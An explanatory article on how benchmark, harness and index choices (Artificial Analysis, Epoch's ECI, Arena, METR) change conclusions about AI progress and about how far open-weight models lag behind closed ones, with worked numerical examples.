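# How the choice of benchmarks changes conclusions about AI progress

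## What do benchmarks, indices and trend lines measure?

Claims about progress in artificial intelligence mostly rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare them. The choice of benchmark matters a good deal. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, compared a popular index with 18 separate measures from the same provider and found that the same models, on the same dates, can appear to be converging on one measure and staying apart on another.

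### What goes into a score

GPQA Diamond is among the simplest benchmarks. It has 198 four-option multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. But whoever runs it must still write an instruction to go with each question and choose a temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, looked at four public implementations and found a different instruction in each, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch varied both the instruction and the temperature on one of OpenAI's models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with only 198 questions.

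The choices matter more when a benchmark requires the model to take many steps, for instance to repair a faulty program. The model then works inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that provides its tools and prompts and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch found that changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15%.

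ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions, provides a more extreme case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects, and it scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. On that harness, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at a somewhat lower setting. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, but only between 96.7% and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

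Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that this was a mistake because the scores came from different harnesses (TNW, a technology news site, had made the same mistake). On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra beat Sol by 55 points. The other 37 points of the gap came from switching harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games also varied, from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also suggest that the harness affects scores.

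François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He grants that this may treat providers unequally, but finds that tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Standard harness seems better for comparing companies, and the adapter for finding out what a customer could get from Astra. For a trend, using the same harness throughout matters most.

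An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so many companies may host the same model, whereas a closed model is available only through its provider. Epoch ran several open-weight models through different hosts and got different scores, partly because some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. The hosts did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Epoch says it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. An evaluator who misses them will make new open-weight models look further behind than they are.

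### Saturation, and why it forces benchmarks together

Even a carefully run benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they compared the gap in score between the first and fifth models with the error expected from a test of that size. The gap was small enough on 29 of the 60 for them to call saturation high or very high.

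That count also includes benchmarks on which the leading models are bunched together at low scores, because the measure does not check how close they are to a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it. The bands also depend on the measure's settings. Using the top three models instead of the top five moved more than half of the benchmarks into a different band, although the benchmarks' ranking changed little.

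It is also unclear whether keeping a benchmark private helps prevent saturation. The makers of a private benchmark withhold the tasks or the answers so that developers cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, but they had only 4 private ones to compare with 56 public ones, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

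Benchmarks also fail to separate models that are too weak for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and the much more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the other extreme, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get very high scores on WinoGrande, an old test of everyday reasoning. No single benchmark can separate the models of one year and also those of several years later, so studying a longer period requires combining benchmarks.

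Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both. B's two results show how much harder the new benchmark is, so A and C can be compared through B. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They excluded every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks to increase the overlap between benchmarks.

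### Indices, benchmark sets and frontiers

An index gives each model one number, calculated from its scores on several benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method of Ho and colleagues to data that Epoch keeps updating, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of current benchmarks. A headline index is the single index on which a claim about progress rests. An analyst can instead use a benchmark set, which is several benchmarks whose results the analyst keeps separate before making any summary.

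An index is based on the assumption that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say outright that this assumption is false, but adopt it for simplicity. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly objects that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single number hides which capabilities the open models have matched. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models 4 months behind on the ECI, but about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

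Trend lines usually follow the frontier, the best score that any model in a group has reached by a given date. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a coding benchmark called WeirdML, plots one such curve for open-weight models and one for closed models. Each curve jumps when a model sets a new record and stays flat until the next record.

### Levels, differences and rates

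People use these curves to make claims about levels (scores are rising), differences (one group is catching up with another or falling behind) and rates (progress is accelerating). Each kind of claim needs stronger assumptions about the scale than the one before.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its scoring rule squared a model's efficiency, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, so a model that took ten times as many actions as a person on a level of the game received 1% for that level rather than 10%. In a hypothetical case, two groups of models have efficiency that grows, before squaring, by 20 points every quarter.

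| Quarter | Leader, plain | Follower, plain | Difference | Leader, squared | Follower, squared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 64 | 36 | 28 |

Scores rise on both scales, and the claim about levels still holds because it requires only that a higher number means a better result. But for the same models, the plain scale shows the leader improving steadily and the follower staying a constant distance behind, while the squared scale shows the leader accelerating and the follower falling further behind.

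Anyone who says that the gap in points has grown or shrunk therefore has to assume that a point is worth the same on the two stretches of the scale being compared. Anyone who says that progress has accelerated has to assume that a point is worth the same throughout the leader's history, which over several years usually spans benchmarks that have been joined together.

Some changes of scale do not cause this problem. The method of Ho and colleagues leaves the zero point and the size of the unit open, and they fix both by reference to WinoGrande. A different choice would shift or stretch the scale and change the numbers on it, but not which of two distances is larger or whether a curve bends upwards. Squaring the numbers could change both. Ho and colleagues rule out such distortions by assuming that scores follow a particular S-shaped curve as capability grows, so claims of acceleration based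 on their scale depend on that assumption.

### Gap and lag

There are two ways to measure how far one group is behind another. The gap is the difference in points between their frontiers on the same date. The lag is the number of months between one group reaching a score and the other reaching it. Many writers use "gap" for both, but one can grow while the other shrinks.

If a leader has long gained 2 points a month and now stands at 60, and a follower stands at 50, the gap is 10 points. The lag is 5 months, because the leader stood at 50 five months ago. The table shows two ways this example could continue.

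| | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 50 | 10 points | 5 months |
| Two months on, if the leader speeds up to 5 points a month | 70 | 60 | 10 points | 2 months |
| Six months on, if the leader slows to 1 point a month | 66 | 60 | 6 points | 6 months |

If the leader speeds up and the follower keeps pace, the gap stays at 10 points while the lag falls from 5 months to 2. Analysts will then report rapid catching up if they count months, but none if they count points. If the leader slows down, the gap can shrink while the lag grows.

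Lag on a single benchmark depends only on when the leader and follower reached each score, so it has the advantage of staying the same under a nonlinear rescaling that preserves the order of scores. In the earlier table, the follower is exactly one quarter behind whether or not the scores are squared. The disadvantage is that lag depends partly on how fast the leader improves.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of 3 months and around 7 points behind on the ECI. For the period since January 2026, it gives 4 months and 8 points. The months are safer to compare because the size of a point appears to differ between the two editions. Epoch described the 7 points in October as similar to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those models are only 2.7 points apart in the table behind the later figures. The rise from 7 to 8 points is therefore not evidence that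 the gap widened.

### Looking backward and looking forward

Lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. Backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as D − T, where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. In a June 2026 snapshot, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier, so the backward-looking lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, a gap of 9 points.

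Forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. For June 2026, that means the wait until some open-weight model scores 60 on the same version of the index. People often want this figure because they want to know when a capability that only a few companies now control will be open to anyone. Nobody can measure it on the day, but one can forecast it by extending the follower's trend line, or give the time that has already passed as a minimum.

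Backward-looking and forward-looking lags use the same intervals but attach them to different dates. The 3.4 months between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 are both the backward-looking lag for June and the forward-looking lag for March, although nobody could have known the latter in March. If an analyst in June plots forward-looking lags for the scores that the leader first reached in April, the plot will include only scores that the follower matched within two months, because the slower cases have no figure yet. The latest lags on the trend line will therefore look short even if the follower is no quicker than before.

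## How are the best-known indices of AI capability calculated?

The meaning of a one-point gap depends on how an index turns test results into points. Four methods are widely used. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averages their scores on a set of benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to scores from many sources. The website Arena asks the public to vote for the better of two answers. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own, compares a model's success on tasks with the time people need to complete them.

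### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs the tests for its index itself and adds up the results using fixed weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, which has nine tests in four categories. Each category counts for a quarter of the total, and the maximum score is 100.

| Category | Test | Content | Weight | Gain worth one index point |
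|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long business projects | 15% | 133 rating points |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 office workflows in simulated apps | 5% | 131 tasks |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% | 20 tasks |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | 9 tasks |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks in a computer terminal | 10% | 7 tasks |
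| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research tasks in a terminal | 15% | 5 tasks |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | 4 problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | 300 more correct answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level questions | 10% | 100 questions |

The last column follows from the weights. A model gains one index point if it improves by one percentage point on every test, or by more on a single test. If it improves only on Terminal-Bench-Science, it needs a gain of 6.7 percentage points, which means solving about 5 more of the 70 tasks.

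When version 5.0 came out in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at its maximum reasoning effort, scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on the CritPt problems. Its contribution from the Science category was therefore:

0.15 × 59 + 0.10 × 61 = 8.85 + 6.10 = 14.95

That gives the model about 15 of a possible 25 points, toward its total of 58. (Artificial Analysis has since regraded CritPt, so the exact figure may have changed.) Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and 45% on the same two tests, which gives it 9.6 points. Its total was 46, so Science accounts for a little over 5 of the 12 points between the two models. Anyone with the scores and weights can break down a difference this way, which is an advantage of a weighted average.

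The scores that go into the average are calculated in different ways. GDP.pdf gives credit for an attempt only if it meets every criterion for the task, and there are about 13 criteria per task. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 13 in about 25% of attempts. If it improves to 95% on each criterion, its score roughly doubles, to about 51%. FrontierCode gives zero to an attempt that fails any blocking check, such as one that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change.

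AA-Briefcase gives each model a rating, which Artificial Analysis must convert to a percentage before averaging it with other scores. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and Artificial Analysis combines their preferences with the results of pass-or-fail checks to calculate the rating. It then subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in October, 1,812, which becomes 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to its index score. Artificial Analysis chose the range of 2,000. If the range were half as wide, every difference in rating within it would count twice as much.

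AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, accuracy with a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate with a weight of 5%. The non-hallucination rate rewards a model for declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, so a model that declined every question would still get 5 index points.

Artificial Analysis also decides which questions to leave out. CritPt has 70 problems, but seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so the index uses only the other 40. A model that solves those 30 and 61% of the rest would score 78% on the full set instead of 61%. The shorter test separates today's leading models better, but each percentage point represents fewer problems. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are 16 points apart on the 40 problems, but would be 9 points apart on all 70 if both can solve the other 30.

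A model can also have several index scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. Artificial Analysis grades models that cannot read images on all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions, although they receive only the text of the 272 questions that include a picture. That makes sense if the index should measure what a customer gets, but it means part of a text-only model's deficit comes from missing images rather than weaker reasoning.

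Artificial Analysis is confident that its index is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. But the weights are its own judgement of what matters, and it has changed them between versions. Coding, for example, has a weight of 25%, which doesn't suit a company that wants a model only for programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI does not set weights by hand. It uses item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. The central formula gives the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

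score(m, b) = sigmoid(a_b × (C_m − D_b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, a_b, determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point.

Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML works over a wider range.

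The formula is easier to use when scores are in log-odds. The odds of a score *p* are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are 0 for a score of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.94 for 95%. In these units the formula becomes a straight line, with log-odds equal to a_b × (C_m − D_b).

The formula can put numbers on the earlier example of models A, B and C, in which only B took both an old and a new benchmark. Suppose that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and that B scores 80% on the old one and 50% on the new one. B is then 13.9 points above the old benchmark's difficulty (1.39 divided by 0.1) and level with the new benchmark's difficulty, so the new benchmark is 13.9 points harder. If A scored 50% on the old benchmark and C scored 80% on the new one, C is 27.7 points above A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that C would score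 94% on the old benchmark.

Real scores never agree so neatly, so Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them all. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 results by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. Neither version uses release dates, developers' names or computing power, so if the estimated capabilities rise over time, it is because newer models get better scores on harder benchmarks, not because Epoch assumed they would.

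A model qualifies for Epoch AI's index if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common range. Its scores outside those limits then count too. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a figure of 41 benchmarks, but the list is probably a better guide because Epoch generates it from the settings of the current fit. The list includes the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty, whereas an average would have to treat the corrected version as a replacement.

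Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by reference to WinoGrande, but Epoch fixes the ECI's scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. When a model's capability is close to a benchmark's difficulty, one more ECI point corresponds to a gain of about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI, but the gain is almost zero when the model is far above or below that difficulty.

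Each model's ECI has a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The two anchors have no interval only because Epoch fixed their values. Every other interval describes how far a model is from the anchors, so it includes any uncertainty about the anchors.

The ECI in effect weights benchmarks differently for each model. Epoch assumes that a benchmark's scores vary most around their expected value when that value is 50%, and less as it approaches 0% or 100%. But the curve relating capability to score flattens even faster than this variation shrinks. Epoch's formulas imply that the margin of error on capability is about 2.3 times as wide for a score of 95% as for a score of 50% on the same benchmark. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore has little influence on the ECI of the best models, although it may still be important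 for placing weaker ones. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, has to remove saturated tests by hand.

Epoch AI lists several limits of the ECI. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its field. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, and there is some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Some results come from developers' own reports, so Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting. Because Epoch fits all the results together, a model's ECI can also shift when new results arrive for other models, so comparisons between two models should use values from the same edition.

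Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A score of 2% shows that a benchmark is hard for a model, but it is poor evidence of how much better the model would have to be to reach 50%.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index v1, in October 2026, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the new index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's own evaluations. The index covers the main language models released since November 2022, and its design drew on Epoch's method, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

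Artificial Analysis bases its index on evaluations that it runs itself, while Epoch combines its own tests with results from elsewhere. The Artificial Analysis results should therefore have fewer differences in harness and prompt, but they depend on one company's choice of tests.

The two indices also have different scales. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news item, put the leading closed model at 368 on the Progress Index in early December 2026 and the leading open-weight model at 337. That 31-point gap cannot be compared with a 31-point gap on the ECI, where GPT-5 is only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

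Artificial Analysis uses the Progress Index for its charts of capability over time and the Intelligence Index for ranking current models. This seems sensible, because a weighted average of today's hardest tests is easy to understand but cannot score a 2023 model that nobody has run on them, while item response theory can.

### Arena ratings

Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. A visitor types in a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the votes together. On the usual scale, the rating difference between models A and B gives an expected win rate:

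chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If the ratings are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. The higher-rated model's chance rises to 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200, and 91% with 400. When the ratings are close, each point changes the expected win rate by about 0.14 percentage points, so a 10-point lead means winning about 51 or 52 of every 100 votes.

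The formula has the same form as Epoch's, but it uses the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty and the same slope for every comparison. It also links models indirectly, as Epoch's does. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is rated 200 points above C and should win 76% of votes against it, even if nobody has compared the two. This prediction fails if preferences are circular, for example because C's style appeals to people who dislike A's.

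A rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models. It has no maximum, so it does not saturate as a test with a fixed number of questions does. But voters may not notice when the leading model improves, if their questions are too easy to show the difference or if they cannot tell which answer is correct. The method also needs a steady supply of votes. Ho and colleagues avoid this need by using existing benchmark results. Epoch leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the index requires scores between 0 and 1.

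Artificial Analysis applies the same pairwise method to AA-Briefcase, but uses AI judges instead of the public. It draws each judgement from a panel of three models by different developers to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own family. Pairwise ratings are therefore part of the Intelligence Index, although the overall index is an average.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that people use in daily life. Its researchers first establish how long skilled people take to complete each task in a collection, most of which involves software. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

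chance of success = sigmoid(b × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *H*, is the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50%.

On this curve, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a *b* of 0.6 has a 65% chance of completing a task that takes a person 30 minutes and a 35% chance on one that takes two hours. Its chance reaches 80% on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. The 80% horizon is thus about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so anyone who quotes a horizon needs to give the success rate with it. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. A model may finish an hour-long task in a few minutes, or fail at one that takes a person ten minutes.

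METR's formula also resembles Epoch's, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the time people take on a task as its difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from models' scores. Timing people gives METR's scale a meaning outside AI, though it also makes the result depend on who was timed and which tasks METR chose. METR's formula has a separate slope for each model, while Epoch's has one for each benchmark.

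The two scales are closely correlated. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models covered by both, and checked it on the rest. They found an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 more points corresponded to a horizon roughly twice as long.

A steady rise on the ECI therefore appears as exponential growth in minutes. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis has the equal intervals needed to talk about rates of change. But Epoch says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true within the formula,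 because each rise adds the same amount to the log-odds on any given benchmark. The fit provides no evidence about whether the two rises are equally large in terms of useful work, and Epoch cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

### How much an improvement counts

The same improvement in a test score can count very differently under these methods. The table compares a rise from 50% to 60% with a rise from 90% to 95%. The ECI rows show the result if each benchmark were the only evidence. In the Arena row, the percentages are win rates against one fixed opponent. In the METR row, they are success rates on tasks of one length, with a *b* of 0.6.

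| Measure | From 50% to 60% | From 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Average, percentage points | 10 | 5 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| ECI points, if the benchmark is WeirdML | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| ECI points, if the benchmark is ARC-AGI | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Arena rating points | 70 | 130 |
| METR time horizon | 1.6 times as long | 2.4 times as long |

In an average, a rise from 90% to 95% counts half as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. In item response theory, it counts nearly twice as much if the slopes are equal, because log-odds depend on the ratio of successes to failures. Going from 90% to 95% raises that ratio from 9 to 19, while going from 50% to 60% raises it only from 1 to 1.5.

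Both ways of counting can be reasonable. Someone with 100 tasks to hand over gets 10 more done after the first rise and only 5 more after the second. But for someone who has to check for and repair every failure, the second rise halves the failures, from 10 to 5, while the first cuts them by only a fifth, from 50 to 40.

The larger jump near the top is also less certain, because scores there measure capability imprecisely. Errors in a benchmark make this worse. If 4% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 96%, and the formula will treat the missing 4% as a limit on the model's ability.

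Under item response theory, a gain near the top of one benchmark can count for less than a gain in the middle of another, because benchmarks differ in slope. A rise from 50% to 60% on WeirdML corresponds to 5.1 ECI points, while a rise from 90% to 95% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 3.6.

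## How did one index show a lag vanishing while 18 benchmarks showed it steady?

In mid-2026, a chart of backward-looking lag circulated on Twitter, showing open-weight models catching up with closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Jamie Dborin extended the trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), then checked it against other measures. Dborin is the founder of Doubleword, a company that runs trained models for customers.

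On the index, the lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. A straight line through the lag reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after Dborin wrote.

Dborin then repeated the calculation on 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes, and drew a box plot of their lags for each month. The trend in the average lag was almost flat, at just under 5 months. Coding was the main exception, with a lag that fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag rose moderately.

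The flat average implies that the other rises were small. If all 18 measures were in the average throughout, a fall of 13 or 14 months in coding would offset a rise of about 0.8 months on each of the other 17. The average without coding would have risen from about 4.3 months to 5.1.

This is a short company blog post, and Dborin argues against its title. Dborin concludes that one could predict either that open models will catch up by Christmas or that they will stay 5 months behind and perhaps fall further back. The post gives no margin of error for the December date or for the flat average.

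### A second calculation on the same index

Yaroslav Bulatov (yaroslavvb) also calculated the lag on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, using the 23 of 324 open-weight models that had set a new open-weight record. The lag ranged from 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024, to 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 3.4 months for the latest record, set by GLM-5.2.

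Bulatov's figures support Dborin's finding that the lag on the index had shrunk a great deal, but Dborin measures the lag every month, while Bulatov measures it only when an open-weight model sets a record. If such a model is 3 months behind on its release and no better open-weight model comes out for another 4 months, Dborin's measure climbs to 7 months while Bulatov's chart still shows 3. Bulatov's method therefore tends to give shorter lags.

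### Why coding counts for so much

A short derivation shows how the index lag can fall while the average of the separate lags stays the same. Suppose that benchmark *i* has weight w_i in the index, that the closed frontier on it rises by s_i points a month, and that open-weight models are L_i months behind. They are then s_i × L_i points behind on that benchmark. Adding up the weighted gaps gives the gap on the index:

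index gap = sum(w_i × s_i × L_i)

The closed frontier on the index rises by sum(w_i × s_i) points a month. Dividing the gap by that speed gives the lag in months:

index lag ≈ sum(w_i × s_i × L_i) / sum(w_i × s_i)

The index lag is therefore also an average of the separate lags, but each lag counts in proportion to its benchmark's weight multiplied by its speed. Two benchmarks with equal weights in the index can affect the lag very differently if their speeds differ.

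Suppose there are four equally weighted benchmarks, and closed models gain 6 points a month on coding and 1 point a month on each of the other three. The lag falls sharply on coding and rises on the other three.

| | Speed, points a month | Lag before, months | Lag after, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | 15 | 2 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Index lag | | 11 | 3.7 |
| Mean of the four lags | | 6 | 5.75 |
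| Median of the four lags | | 3 | 7 |

The equal weights cancel out, so the index lags are:

before: (6×15 + 1×3 + 1×3 + 1×3) / 9 = 99 / 9 = 11

after: (6×2 + 1×7 + 1×7 + 1×7) / 9 = 33 / 9 = 3.7

Coding has a quarter of the weight in the index but accounts for 6 of the 9 points that closed models gain each month across the four benchmarks, so it determines two-thirds of the index lag. An analyst could use these numbers to report that the lag has fallen by two-thirds (using the index), hardly moved (using the mean) or more than doubled (using the median).

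The formula assumes that progress on each benchmark is roughly linear over the lag and that no benchmark is saturated. The example strains both assumptions, because at 6 points a month, a 15-month lag means a gap of 90 points, nearly all of a 100-point scale. The next table keeps the same lags but varies the rate of progress in coding.

| Coding speed, points a month | Index lag before, months | Index lag after, months |
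|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 3.7 |

When all four benchmarks move at the same speed, the index lag equals the mean lag. When coding moves three times as fast as the others, the index lag still halves, and the initial gap on coding is a more believable 45 points.

Rough figures from Dborin and Bulatov fit the middle row surprisingly well. If the lag was 15 months in coding and averaged 4.3 months elsewhere, coding would have to determine about 51% of the index lag to produce Bulatov's peak of 9.8 months. With later lags of 1.5 months in coding and 5.1 elsewhere, coding would have to determine 47% to produce the 3.4 months Bulatov found in June. A benchmark with a quarter of the weight determines half of the index lag if it moves three times as fast as the others. This check is loose because Dborin's 15 months may not date from the same month as Bulatov's peak,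 and the other 17 measures differ from the rest of the index. But it suggests that coding could have caused most of the fall in the index lag without moving implausibly fast.

The index lag can fall even when the lag on every benchmark stays the same. Suppose that open-weight models stay 2 months behind on coding and 7 months behind on the other three benchmarks. If coding speeds up from 1 point a month to 6, the index lag drops from 5.75 months to 3.7. Open-weight developers would have achieved something by keeping up with faster progress in coding, but they would be just as many months behind on each benchmark.

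The derivation also assumes that the same model leads on every benchmark. But an index follows the best single model's total, which is usually lower than the total of the best scores on each test. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests and five other models led the remaining six. The formula is therefore better for explaining the direction of a trend than for calculating a lag to the nearest week.

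Coding may plausibly behave differently from the rest. Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding because developers can train on public code from GitHub and automatically check whether a program works. He also suspects that the Artificial Analysis index had become unrepresentative of the true frontier, rather than that open models were closer than ever.

### Weaknesses of the two readings

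The forecast of a zero lag depends heavily on which points the line passes through. A line from Bulatov's peak of 9.8 months in December 2024 to the low of 2.2 months in April 2026 reaches zero in September 2026. Ending the line at GLM-5.2's 3.4 months in June instead moves that date to the end of March 2027, so one more model delays it by over six months. A fit to all 23 points would be steadier than these two lines, but a date as exact as 3 December still suggests more precision than the data support.

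A falling lag may also level off before it reaches zero. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories, which make many of the leading open-weight models, have made much of their progress through distillation, or training on another model's output. Several laboratories deny this. Developers who do depend on distillation have to wait for the closed model to come out, so they can shorten the lag but will have trouble eliminating it.

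The early part of the trend is also weak. Bulatov applied the June 2026 version of the index to models from every year, and warns that its tests are so hard that the 2023 models score near the bottom, which makes their order noisy. Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, scored above stronger open models of the time, such as Mixtral 8×7B and Llama-2-70B, so Bulatov removed it by hand. Some of the index's scores for older models have also been estimates, pending Artificial Analysis' own tests, and the downloadable data do not clearly mark which ones.

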